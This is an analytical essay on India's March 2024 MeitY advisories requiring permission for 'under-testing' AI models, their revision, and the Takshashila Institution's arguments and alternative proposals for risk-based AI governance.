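# The Takshashila Institution and India's March 2024 advisory on AI models

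## What the March 2024 advisory required and what its revision changed

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which makes internet policy, issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering AI models still under test to users in India. Start-ups, lawyers and investors protested within days. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a revised version that dropped the permission requirement and kept most of the rest. Both advisories concerned the duties of intermediaries, the Indian legal term for services that store or transmit information for others, such as social networks, search engines and web hosts.

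The Takshashila Institution is a public policy think tank in Bengaluru. Its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme studies technology policy and how it affects relations between countries. Takshashila scholars objected to government control over which AI models reach the public. How far their objections apply to the advisory depends on what MeitY demanded and how legally binding the demand was.

### From deepfakes to Gemini

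Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) gives intermediaries "safe harbour", meaning they are not liable for what their users post if they meet certain duties of care. The IT Rules of 2021 spell out those duties. Rule 3(1)(b), reproduced in the compliance firm Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, lists eleven kinds of content that an intermediary must make reasonable efforts to keep off its service. They include obscenity, impersonation, misinformation, copyright infringement, threats to public order and anything that violates another law.

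MeitY began applying these rules to deepfakes in late 2023. Amber Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes a November notice that asked large social media platforms to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint. MeitY sent another notice, this time to all intermediaries, on 26 December. That date appears in both the first advisory and the answer that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state (a junior minister) for electronics and IT, gave Parliament on 2 February 2024 (MeitY, *Regulating AI and Deepfakes*, 2024). *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, incorrectly gives the date as 23 December. Chandrasekhar said MeitY had told intermediaries to remind users at every login of what they may not post and to remove misinformation, including deepfakes, and had warned them that they would automatically lose safe harbour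 if they did not comply. None of the directions in his answer concerned the release of AI models.

Later that month a user posted screenshots of Google's chatbot Gemini answering whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. The reply was that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky had produced no similar answer, according to the South China Morning Post. Chandrasekhar called the reply a direct violation of the IT Rules and of criminal law. A Google spokesperson responded that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics. Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* recounts that Chandrasekhar had made a similar charge in November, after Gemini's predecessor Bard described the pro-government website OpIndia as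 biased.

The first advisory came days later. Its text does not mention Gemini, and accounts of its origin differ. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, relays press reports that the notice grew out of work on a planned Digital India Act. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) report an official's suggestion that the notice reflected another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. The timing makes Gemini the likely trigger, though the permission requirement may have had a longer history inside government.

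### The duties in the first advisory

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) is a two-page letter to "all intermediaries / platforms". It opens with a complaint that these firms were failing in their duties under the IT Rules, then adds new duties.

The advisory first required intermediaries to ensure that AI models, software or algorithms on their services did not let users post or share content already unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act. "Ensure" is stronger than the rule's own wording, "reasonable efforts".

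The advisory also required platforms to ensure that their computer systems, with or without AI, did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". India was weeks from a general election. This duty had a much weaker legal basis. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Scroll that the IT Rules contain nothing about bias, and MeitY did not explain the word. Compliance would also have been hard. Arya Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that bias can enter a system at any stage from design to deployment, and that many Indian languages give nouns a gender, so a bias check built for English will not work for them.

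The advisory also required firms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms available to users on the "Indian Internet". Under the same clause, firms had to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output, and they could use a "consent popup" to tell users about it.

The advisory, the IT Act and the IT Rules did not define "under-testing / unreliable". Readers disagreed about what "under-testing" meant. AZB & Partners paraphrased it as "untested", the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan as "under-tested", and JSA as "under-trial". These terms describe, respectively, a model that nobody has tested, one that its developer has tested too little, and one still in trials. "Unreliable" was a bigger problem, because every language model makes mistakes. Tripathy notes that even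 the most widely used tools have error margins, and that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory by which a firm could show that its model was reliable enough. Google had just said publicly that Gemini might not always be reliable, so on a literal reading the advisory required a permit for a finished commercial product used by millions.

The advisory also lacked an application procedure. In *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory*, the technology forum Hasgeek collected complaints from developers, founders and lawyers who could not tell which office to apply to or how to apply.

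Platforms also had to warn users, in their terms of service and elsewhere, that unlawful content could lead to its removal, the loss of their account and punishment. If a service let people create or alter text, audio or video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake, MeitY advised it to attach a label or a "permanent unique metadata or identifier" to that content. The label or identifier was to show that the content had been made with the service's tools, or to identify the user, the service and the "creator or first originator".

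That last element went well beyond existing law. Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules already provides for tracing a first originator, but only for large social media companies and a limited set of grave matters, such as state security, public order and sexual abuse. The advisory extended tracing to every intermediary and to anything that could mislead. The technology was also weak. AZB & Partners observed that people can easily remove a watermark at the point of origin, which leaves the hosting platform with nothing to detect.

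MeitY ended the advisory by warning that breaches of the IT Act or the Rules could lead to prosecution under the Act and the criminal code. It asked for compliance "with immediate effect" and for an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days.

### Whether MeitY had the power

In its letter, MeitY "advised" and "requested", but it also wrote that firms "must" have permission. Ministers soon said that the advisory was not binding, and most lawyers who wrote about it agreed. Sinha explains that an advisory has no statutory force and tells the public about existing law. No existing law required a permit for an AI model, so Tripathy thought the permission requirement was arguably an overreach, an attempt to set up licensing that the IT Act does not provide for. JSA found a power to issue guidance in Rule 13 of the IT Rules, but that power concerns publishers, and JSA doubted that it extends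 to AI governance.

A second dispute was whether the IT Rules apply to chatbots at all. Intermediaries have limited liability for the information they carry for others, while publishers are fully liable for their own. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at the firm Trilegal, told Scroll that Rule 3(1)(b) deals with third-party information. A chatbot learns from millions of opinions and composes a reply, so in his view it does not pass on anyone else's content and cannot break the rule. Tripathy treats OpenAI's ChatGPT as an intermediary to which the advisories apply directly. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy outlet Medianama, said that an exchange between a user and a chatbot is private, and that whoever posts the screenshot makes it public.

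Narendran's reading of the definition is the better one. If Gemini is not an intermediary for its own answers, Chandrasekhar's charge under the IT Rules fails, but Google also loses its claim to safe harbour for those answers. A lawyer whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed said the Act's categories are "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

Firms had reasons to obey the advisory even though ministers called it non-binding. Some of its duties restated Rule 3, so a platform that ignored them might also break the rule and lose safe harbour. Tripathy makes this point about the revised advisory, and it holds for the first. The permission requirement had no such rule behind it, and ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) says platforms could contest or delay acting on advisories "without consequence". Many complied anyway to manage risk, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva.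 A company with millions of Indian users has reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry that writes its rules. Chandrasekhar, the minister, added another when he said the notice was "signalling that this is the future of regulation", in a TechCrunch report reposted as Kowatek's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*.

### The backlash and the start-up exemption

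Founders complained that the permission requirement would kill start-ups and leave the field to giant corporations that could pay for testing and approvals. The developers in Hasgeek's document made the same point and asked MeitY to extend the deadline and consult the public. Martin Casado of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the advisory a "travesty", according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *India AI Approval Requirements*.

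On 4 March the minister, Chandrasekhar, replied on X that the permission requirement was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups", as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Advisory Applicable on Big Platforms, Not on Start-Ups*. In another post, he described permission, labels and consent as "an insurance policy for platforms that can otherwise be sued by consumers".

The advisory's text addressed all intermediaries and platforms, with no exemption for start-ups, and a minister's post on X cannot amend it. The line between platforms and start-ups was also unclear, because Indian law on intermediaries defines neither term and a start-up can have a very large user base. The nearest legal category is the "significant social media intermediary", a social network with at least five million registered users in India. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above Chandrasekhar, indicated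 on the same day that the government meant the advisory for these companies.

The list of recipients supports the ministers' account of their intent. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) names eight recipients of the March notices, all of them large: Google (for Gemini), Microsoft (for OpenAI), and the social networks and messaging services ShareChat, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. But a lawyer advising a start-up would have had to go by the advisory's text, which covered everyone.

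The insurance argument is harder to defend. Sinha asked which legal provision lets the government shield a platform from liability in return for seeking permission, and found none. Sinha also argued that if permission did offer protection, it made no sense to deny that protection to start-ups, which can least afford a lawsuit.

### What changed on 15 March

The revised advisory took effect immediately and replaced the first, but the December advisory stayed in place. The table compares the first advisory's text with the revised duties as Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan and AZB & Partners describe them.

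| Provision | First advisory, 1 March | Revised advisory, 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | Same |
| Unlawful content | Content unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Kept, and extended to other laws in force |
| Bias and electoral integrity | Systems must not permit bias or threaten elections | Same |
| Government permission | Required for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Dropped |
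| Label on fallible output | Required for those models | Kept |
| Consent popup | Suggested | Kept, "or equivalent mechanism" |
| Warning to users | Required, including in terms of service | Kept |
| Marks on synthetic media | Identify the service's tools, or the user, the service and the first originator | Identify the service's tools, and whoever later changes the item |
| Status report | Due in 15 days | Dropped |
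| Threat of prosecution | Intermediaries, platforms or users | Kept |

MeitY thus removed the two provisions that gave the government something to approve or inspect. The revision was stricter on content, because firms now had to keep AI tools from producing content that broke any Indian law. Lawyers disagreed about the change to metadata. In Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's comparison, the duty to identify later changes replaces the duty to identify the originator, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) treats it as an additional duty.

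The advisory's text covered all intermediaries from the start, and only the ministers' statements had narrowed it, so JSA is mistaken in also counting a wider set of addressees among the changes. MeitY did not write the start-up exemption into the new version. It also left "under-testing" and "unreliable" undefined, though this mattered less now that a firm in doubt could add a disclaimer instead of having to wait for an official's answer.

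The revised advisory was still in force when Mohanty and Sahu published their study in November 2024. Its labelling duty has since become law. Pramod Kumar Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that MeitY amended the IT Rules in February 2026 to require clear labels on synthetic media and, where feasible, permanent metadata, with loss of safe harbour as the penalty. Neither those amendments nor the AI Governance Guidelines that the government issued in November 2025 restored the permission requirement.

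The legal standing of advisories may change, however. In March 2026 MeitY proposed a new Rule 3(4), under which an intermediary would have to obey the ministry's written advisories and directions to keep its safe harbour. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) objects that these executive instructions would replace court orders or government notifications. The rule was still a proposal in August, when an official said that MeitY might bring it into force separately from the other amendments, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Under the draft, each direction would have to state its legal basis, define its scope and be consistent with the IT Act. It would have been difficult for the March 2024 permission requirement to meet any of these conditions.

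## Takshashila's arguments on government control of AI and on innovation

No Takshashila scholar is known to have commented publicly on the permission requirement during the two weeks it was in force. The think tank's arguments about government control come from its scholars' papers and columns on AI policy in general, most of them written before March 2024. Its scholars discussed the advisory a year later, in a survey of how different governments deal with AI.

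### What Takshashila scholars wrote about the advisory

In that survey, *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025), Reddy, Panicker and colleagues scored the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria: transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal wellbeing, and the state's capacity to govern. They counted the March 2024 advisory among India's measures for transparency and for societal wellbeing. They cite the revised version of 15 March, and in assessing India they do not evaluate the permission requirement that MeitY had removed.

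Takshashila's paper is inconsistent about how binding the advisory was. The main analysis says the advisory "recommends" labels on deepfakes and places it in a "voluntary ethical framework". An appendix says the advisory "requires" those labels and "mandates" that platforms stop their AI models from allowing unlawful content. Both descriptions have some basis, since an advisory has no statutory force but this one partly restated rules that do. Overall, the paper describes India's approach as light-touch, which is partly a criticism, because it also finds that India lacks comprehensive rules for the broad risks of AI.

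Six Takshashila scholars list licensing requirements among the tools of transparency and accountability, and they count restrictions on market participation when they score a country on innovation. The advisory's permission requirement was both, so by their criteria it would probably have raised India's score on transparency and accountability and lowered it on innovation. The scholars thus treated licensing as a trade-off and did not oppose it outright.

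China comes closest to the first advisory among the countries in Reddy and colleagues' survey. Providers there must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they launch a generative AI service, which Reddy and colleagues describe as a preference for "proactive, centralised governance". China has an agency for this work, the Cyberspace Administration of China, whereas MeitY asked for something similar without naming an office to handle it.

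### Recommendations first, binding rules later

On 14 February 2024, about two weeks before the first advisory, Takshashila held a conference on the impact and governance of AI. It published the four conference papers on 11 March, between the two advisories, as a compendium, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sahu, Upadhyaya and colleagues. The papers were written before both advisories, so they cannot be a reply to either.

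Bharat Sharma and Saurabh Todi wrote the paper that bears most directly on government control. They studied how the world governs other key technologies to find lessons for AI, and concluded that AI needs a "nimble and recommendatory approach", which leaves room for "more direct, targeted, and binding measures as the technology matures". The usual reason for starting with recommendations is that regulators know least early on. If they misjudge where the harm will come from, they can easily correct a recommendation, but a binding rule may already have driven firms out of the market.

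Sharma and Todi did not apply their argument to the advisory, and the first advisory does not fit it neatly. It was legally a recommendation, which is where they would have a government start. But its content, a permit before release and a threat of prosecution, was at the strict end of their scale, and it was not targeted. MeitY started with the strictest tool available and then switched to labels.

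The labelling duty followed the order that Sharma and Todi preferred. MeitY advised platforms to label synthetic media in 2024 and made labels compulsory in February 2026, giving firms almost two years to adjust.

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, written for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore in May 2024, Nachiappan (2024) also called the government nimble, but for another reason. He took the issue and quick withdrawal of the advisory as evidence of an agile AI policy. Correcting a mistake in two weeks certainly does less damage than defending it, but firms also need to be able to predict what a government will do, and India's record was confusing. According to Mohanty and Sahu's study for the Carnegie Endowment, the government told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI or regulation of its growth. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint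 for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. The advisory came after almost a year of quiet, and a founder who had planned around the statement to Parliament would have been badly unprepared for it.

Waiting for a technology to mature before regulating it also has difficulties. Someone has to judge when it has matured, and by then the largest firms may have hundreds of millions of users and the lawyers to contest new rules. Some harms also arrive early. Convincing fake videos of politicians were already a worry in India before the 2024 election, when generative AI was far from mature. The wait that Sharma and Todi propose works best for harms that a government can still repair after they appear.

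### Who gains from a permit

Nitin Pai, Takshashila's co-founder and director, had a different worry, that large AI companies wanted regulation. His column *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority* appeared in the business newspaper Mint on 14 August 2023, more than six months before the first advisory. It compared the AI companies that were then warning governments about their own products to the established telephone companies of 20 years earlier, which had spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". Pai suspected that the AI companies similarly wanted to keep out new competitors and gain more power over public policy. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to govern.

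Pai claimed that AI companies asked for regulation partly to protect their position. His evidence was that OpenAI and Google could simply stop developing their products if they really thought them dangerous. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company may sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and also that stopping alone would only mean losing the market to a less careful rival. Such a company would ask for rules that bind everyone, as the AI companies did. Pai's claim is still plausible, since it concerns only part of their motive.

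The regulatory capture argument does not explain where the permission requirement came from. There is no sign that Google or OpenAI asked for it. A minister's anger at Google likely triggered it, and the known recipients of the March notices were large companies, so MeitY was, if anything, acting against the incumbents.

But a rule can protect large companies even if they never asked for it. Most of the cost of a permit does not depend on the size of the firm. Suppose testing a model and preparing an application costs five million rupees. That is five paise per user for a service with 100 million users, and 500 rupees per user for one with 10,000. Delay is also harder on small firms. Google can earn money from its other products while it waits, but a start-up with a year's funding that waits three months has used a quarter of it. And once a permit system exists, the firms that deal with the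 ministry every week are well placed to influence which tests count as proof of reliability, so regulatory capture could still have come later.

Bharath Reddy, a researcher in Takshashila's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, gives a more detailed picture of the barriers that newcomers already face. Reddy (2024), in *Building the Yard*, published four days before the first advisory, divides the AI supply chain into data, computation, models and applications, as Takshashila had done in the Takshashila Institution's *A Pathway to AI Governance* (2023). He finds obstacles at every stage:

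- **Data:** Large platforms hold proprietary data that competitors cannot get, such as the code stored on GitHub or the web indexes of search engines. Studies that Reddy cites expected developers to run out of high-quality public text by 2027.
- **Computation:** Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65 percent of the world market for cloud computing, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for the chips that AI needs.
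- **Models:** India had 16 percent of the world's AI workers, but more than 80 percent of its best AI researchers moved abroad.

A single company can also control several stages. Google trains its own models on its own computers with its own data, then builds them into products that people already use. Reddy concluded that Indian companies would struggle to build world-class models but could compete well in applications built on models.

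The permission requirement covered "AI models, software or algorithms", so it extended to the application stage, where Reddy thought Indian firms had their best chance. A small company in Bengaluru that built a tutoring app on a foreign model might have needed permission for the app, and would also have depended on permission for the underlying model. The problem would have been worse with a freely downloadable model, because its foreign developer might have had no business in India and no reason to apply to MeitY. The Indian company would then have had to prove the reliability of a model it did not build. Putting that burden on users of open models is hard to reconcile with the preference for open technologies stated on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

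The government has also been spending to lower the same barriers. Reddy and colleagues put the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, at more than $1.2 billion, including $533 million over five years for computing capacity for start-ups, researchers and students. A permit requirement would have added a burden to releasing a model while the state was subsidising model development.

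### Whether exempting start-ups solves the problem

If small firms did not need permission, as Chandrasekhar promised on X, the most obvious form of the entry-barrier argument would no longer apply. The rule would even have favoured newcomers, because only their largest competitors would have had to wait for permission. That might appeal to anyone who shares Pai's suspicion of incumbents.

The exemption would not have fully protected start-ups. Many of them build on models from Google or OpenAI, so if approval for one of those models had been refused or long delayed, they would have been affected too. A start-up that grew would eventually have lost its exemption, probably just as it began to threaten a larger rival. Nobody could say at what size this would happen, because the nearest legal threshold covers only social networks. Investors would also have hesitated to fund a company whose right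 to operate depended on a social media post.

The European Union has tried to reduce the burden on small firms without exempting them from its rules. According to Reddy and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives start-ups lower maximum fines and priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can test a system under supervision before releasing it. Their main duties depend on the system's risk. Basing duties on risk is more coherent than exempting firms by size, since a small company's medical chatbot can harm a patient as much as a large company's can.

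Takshashila has since criticised a government working paper on copyright that proposed to help start-ups and to pay creators whose work goes into training data. Reddy (2026), in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, called the goal "noble" but warned that the proposal's "heavy-handed approach" could stall innovation and fail the creators as well. He preferred to let developers use publicly accessible data unless the owner opts out, and to leave proprietary data to commercial licences. His argument is not about permits, but it suggests that an exemption alone would not have satisfied him.

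### Whether MeitY could have run a permit system

Even a well-designed permit needs a government that can administer it. According to Reddy's summary, the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah argue that the hardest tasks for a state combine a large number of transactions, a need for discretion, high stakes for individuals and some degree of secrecy. Tax collection is the standard example. Officials handle millions of cases, have to use their judgement, can ruin a taxpayer, and do much of the work out of public view, so there are many opportunities for error and corruption.

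Reddy used these criteria to ask where AI could help the government. He argued that it could reduce the volume of transactions officials handle and the discretion they exercise, and so make up for a lack of state capacity. In his paper for the February conference, he classified government processes by the same two features to find the most promising uses. The criteria are also suitable for judging AI regulation, though Reddy did not use them that way, and the permission requirement does poorly on them.

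The number of transactions depends on how one reads the advisory. If it applied only to the eight companies that Business Today named, MeitY might have received a few dozen applications a year. Read literally, the advisory would have required an application from every firm that offered an error-prone model to Indian users. It also left open whether an updated model needed a new permit, and developers update their models often.

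Officials' discretion would have been a problem on either reading, because without a definition of "unreliable" or an agreed test for it, the decision would have depended on an official's opinion. Some of the questions have no technical answer. In spring 2024, Rohan Pai and Ashwin Reddy devoted an episode of *All Things Policy*, the Takshashila Institution's daily podcast, to Gemini's image generator. It had drawn America's Founding Fathers as Native American and East Asian men. Pai and Reddy asked whether such a tool should reflect the prejudices in its training data or correct for them. Reasonable people disagree about this, and under a permit system a civil servant would have had to decide it for the whole country.

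A refusal would have shut companies out of one of the world's largest internet markets. Officials would have had a reason to delay decisions, especially in the weeks before an election, because they could expect trouble if they approved a chatbot that later insulted the prime minister, but would probably face no consequences for leaving an application undecided.

The advisory did not require MeitY to publish its criteria or decisions, or to explain refusals. Applicants would also have wanted confidentiality, because evidence about how a model works and where it fails is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would therefore have had little chance to check whether the ministry treated models from critics and allies equally.

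Limiting the rule to large platforms would therefore have solved the problem of volume but not the other three. The duty to label fallible output, which MeitY kept, is much easier to enforce because an inspector can open the app and see whether the label is there. Enforcing the revised advisory's ban on bias still depends heavily on judgement.

A task may be difficult by the Kelkar and Shah criteria and still be one a state should attempt. Governments can approve medicines, even though the stakes are high and much of the evidence is confidential, because they have built specialised agencies with published standards. India could in principle do the same for AI, but it was far from doing so in March 2024. A year later, Reddy and colleagues found only a draft proposal for a Technical Secretariat to monitor AI risks, with no certainty that the government would set it up. The state-capacity argument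 is therefore strong against the permit MeitY announced, but weaker against one a competent regulator might run in the future.

### The case for the advisory

The ministry's defence was that companies should not release products to the public while still testing them. The principle is sound, because people who ask a chatbot about an illness or an election may not know that it is still being tested. Reddy's own essay supports it, citing research in which AI systems for medical diagnosis and for predicting reoffending made more errors for groups that were scarce in the training data. In a country as diverse as India, a model trained mostly on foreign text could fail many people in this way.

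The timing was also defensible. Companies were releasing generative tools to millions of users, a general election was weeks away, and a new law would have taken far too long. An advisory was the fastest instrument MeitY had. Some of its demands were also sensible and easy to meet. The warning to users about unlawful content, for example, may make someone hesitate before sharing a deepfake, and it does not keep any product off the market.

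These points are a good argument for guardrails in general but a much weaker one for the permission requirement. The comparison with cars works only if a product is either on trial or finished, but chatbots still make mistakes long after their commercial release. Developers also find many of those mistakes only when large numbers of people use the product, so keeping unproven models away from the public would have made it harder to test them. If the aim was to make sure that users knew what they were dealing with, the label and the consent popup already did that. If unreliable models were too dangerous to release without a permit, the ministers had no good reason to let start-ups release them without one.

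The urgency of the election also does not explain why MeitY skipped consultation. Founders and lawyers spotted the missing definitions and application procedure within days of the advisory's publication. Discussing a draft for a week would probably have revealed these gaps and still left time to issue the useful parts before voting began.

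## The rules Takshashila proposed in place of prior permission

Takshashila published its own plan for governing AI, *A Pathway to AI Governance*, by Reddy, Pai and three colleagues, in November 2023, before MeitY issued the first advisory. Version 2.0 followed in June 2024, three months after the advisory, but does not mention it. The Pathway is therefore an alternative to prior permission rather than a reply to MeitY.

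Reddy, Pai and their colleagues wrote from what they called a national interest perspective. They thought the worldwide debate about AI ethics and safety had drawn attention away from a more immediate problem, how to govern an industry in which a few companies control most of the inputs. They proposed different measures for each stage of the AI supply chain: data, computation, models and applications. They proposed rules based on risk only for applications. For the other three stages, they mainly wanted more competition and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

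### Data, computing and models

The Takshashila Institution team argues that people own the data they generate when they use digital services, so companies should need their explicit permission to collect, use or sell it. The team proposes a data market like India's Account Aggregator system, which lets people consent to share their financial records between institutions. Someone could, for example, send data from a fitness tracker to a doctor, who would use it to draw up a health plan.

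The team acknowledges that this design suits applications that use a person's data to serve that person, but not the training of models. A start-up that wanted to train a model would gain more from the team's separate proposal to open up public datasets. The archives of the state broadcasters Doordarshan and All India Radio, for example, hold recordings in many Indian languages. A new body of data scientists and cybersecurity experts would set common standards for government data and audit the departments that hold it. Its mandate would cover only non-personal and anonymised data.

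For computing, the team recommends light-touch regulation of cloud companies, with an industry-led body to write codes of conduct and standards. It wants to stop these companies from locking in customers, for instance by charging high fees to move data out. It also wants India to build computing capacity for military and government use and share it with industry and universities. Version 2.0 acknowledges that nobody has a reliable measure of India's existing capacity. It concludes that a modest amount is enough for now, because the country's social problems call for small, specialised models.

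The Takshashila team proposed that governments pay regular grants to important open-source model projects, including foreign ones. Participants at a Takshashila roundtable suggested also funding open models for people who cannot afford to pay, such as those who need screening for oral cancer. The team concedes that misuse of fully open models is harder to control, but still values them for research because other scientists can reproduce the results and do not depend on a company's decisions.

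None of these measures would require developers to get official approval before releasing a product, but they would demand a lot of the same state that seemed unable to run a permit system. The state's record so far is better than Takshashila expected. In April 2025 its scholars predicted with high confidence that the government's subsidised computing capacity would go underused, partly because of bureaucratic friction. Ten months later they admitted they were wrong. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026) counted 38,000 specialised chips on offer and more than 300 users in *State of AI Governance, 2025*. Mistakes in allocating computing time also do less harm than mistakes in issuing permits, because they waste money but don't keep anyone's product off the market.

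### Rules that depend on the use

The Pathway's proposals for AI applications come closest to a substitute for the permission requirement. The Takshashila Institution team recommends risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Government would be cautious about high-stakes uses and leave firms free to experiment elsewhere. The team's model is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. Regulators, developers and users would consult each other regularly, and the rules would change with the technology.

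The proposal is more a general direction than a set of rules. The team does not say which uses count as high-stakes, who would check a firm's assessment, or what would happen to a firm that skipped it. The EU's AI Act covers all of this. According to Reddy and colleagues, the Act bans some uses outright and puts strict duties on others, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Fines for the banned uses can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

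The NIST framework has also become an awkward choice. Goswami and colleagues report that it is being revised to remove its references to fairness and bias. India would need those parts, so it could not simply adopt the revised American text.

### From principles to checks

Takshashila's later papers add some of the missing detail. *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies* (Reddy and Naik, 2025) sets out eight steps for choosing a policy, from understanding the technology to explaining the decision. Like Sharma and Todi, Reddy and Naik warn against strict rules early on. They cite earlier Takshashila work on gene editing that recommended tightening guardrails as a product gets closer to the public. On this view, strict rules at release can be reasonable.

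Reddy and Naik also warn against defining a problem in a way that assumes its solution. Their test is whether the problem has at least three mutually exclusive solutions. "Companies are releasing models without approval" fails because the only solution is approval. A government could respond to "People are acting on wrong answers from chatbots" with labels, certification or fines, so that problem passes.

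Their appendix lists the side effects of each policy tool. They associate licensing and certification with entry barriers and administrative demands, but they also see problems with the milder tools that MeitY kept. Warnings can desensitise consumers, and disclosures can overload them.

Arindam Goswami took a more permissive approach in a March 2025 Takshashila Institution conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence through the Samaaj-Sarkaar-Bazaar Lens* (the Hindi words for society, state and market). He proposed core principles, preferably in a single law, with separate guidelines for each sector. Companies' disclosures would be voluntary, but regulatory sandboxes would be mandatory. He did not explain whether governments would have to offer sandboxes or companies would have to use them. If companies had to go through a sandbox before release, it would work much like a permit.

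By 2026 Takshashila's scholars had grown more worried about weak regulation. In 2023 they had warned that large AI companies might use regulation to protect themselves. In February 2026 Goswami and colleagues wrote that "every major power chose innovation over accountability" in the previous year, and that companies usually put speed before safety.

Takshashila's most detailed proposals came in June 2026, when it commented on draft rules for AI in Indian courts. The draft requires an impact assessment before a court approves any AI system. In its comments, *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, Takshashila accepts this prior approval and asks for a more demanding assessment. It also welcomes the draft's bans on using AI to decide cases, score risk or profile people. Takshashila thus supports approval before use in at least one setting. However, a court would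 be approving tools for its own work, as a careful buyer would, whereas MeitY would have decided which models everyone in India could use.

The draft applies the same checks to all generative AI, but Takshashila would vary them with the task. Someone must verify every case citation in an AI-written research memo, because an invented precedent can change a judgment. Checking every line of a machine-translated routine notice would cost too much, so lighter checks should be enough.

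The draft also allows only in-house audits, to protect source code and court data. Takshashila objects that the public has little reason to trust an audit by the body that bought and runs the system. It recommends outside auditors with security clearance and a duty of confidentiality.

The comments are most useful on overreliance. The draft makes a human officer responsible for every decision, but people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, and they pay less attention as the systems improve. Takshashila wants the assessment to test whether the officer can realistically exercise independent judgment. The system would show how confident it is in each output and would log how often officers accept or override it. An officer who never overrode the system would prompt an investigation. The log alone would not prove overreliance, because an officer may have good reasons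 to agree with a good system. A trial with deliberate errors in the output would show more directly whether officers catch them.

Takshashila asks for separate bias test results by caste, religion, sex, gender, disability, language and economic status. A named officer or body would then certify that the remaining bias is acceptable for the approved purpose. This is more workable than the advisories' demand that systems not permit "any bias", which no system trained on historical data is likely to meet.

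### One model in two products

A hypothetical example shows how the approaches differ. Suppose a company in Bengaluru trains a language model and offers it to the public as a general chatbot. A second company adapts the same model into a triage tool that ranks patients in a hospital's emergency department by urgency. The model sometimes makes mistakes in both products.

The table shows what each party would have to do before launch. The Pathway has no detailed procedure, so its row uses checks from Takshashila's comments on the courts. The example leaves out India's medical-device rules, which might add requirements for the triage tool under all three approaches.

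| Approach | General chatbot | Hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| First advisory | The chatbot company gets the government's permission, labels the output as fallible, and guards against unlawful content and bias. | If the maker offers the tool as an online platform, it does the same. If the hospital runs the tool internally, the advisory probably does not apply. |
| Revised advisory | The company does the same but needs no permission. | The maker does the same as the chatbot company, if the advisory applies at all. |
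| Pathway, with checks from the court comments | The company assesses risks such as loss of privacy and false information, tests for them, tells users about the limits, and decides for itself when to launch. | The maker tests the tool on patients like the hospital's and reports errors by group. An independent auditor checks the results. The hospital tests whether nurses catch mistakes, names a responsible person and decides whether to use the tool. |

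Both advisories put more of the burden on chatbots than on medical triage tools, which are more dangerous. A triage tool that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion can kill, while a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong does little harm. The advisories addressed intermediaries, and a hospital that runs software for its own nurses is probably not one. Even if the advisories applied, a label warning that the output may be unreliable would not help a nurse identify which patients the tool tends to misjudge.

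The Pathway's approach focuses effort on dangerous uses and assigns it to people who can reduce the risk. The maker can retrain the tool, and the hospital can change how nurses use it. An official at MeitY could do neither, and would have had to learn how emergency departments work before judging the application.

The approach works less well for the chatbot, because people also ask chatbots about chest pain. A regulator who sorts products by use would have to decide whether a general chatbot counts as a medical product, a legal adviser or a search engine. If it counts as all of them, the strictest rules apply to everything it does. Some dangerous uses go unregulated if it counts as none.

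### Dangers in the model itself

Rules aimed only at uses could miss dangers that come with the model, whatever product a company builds on it. Suppose the model in the example had learned to break into computer systems. The hospital's audit of the triage tool would probably not reveal this, since nobody would test a triage tool for hacking. A criminal could still exploit the ability through the chatbot, or directly if the developer had released the model for download.

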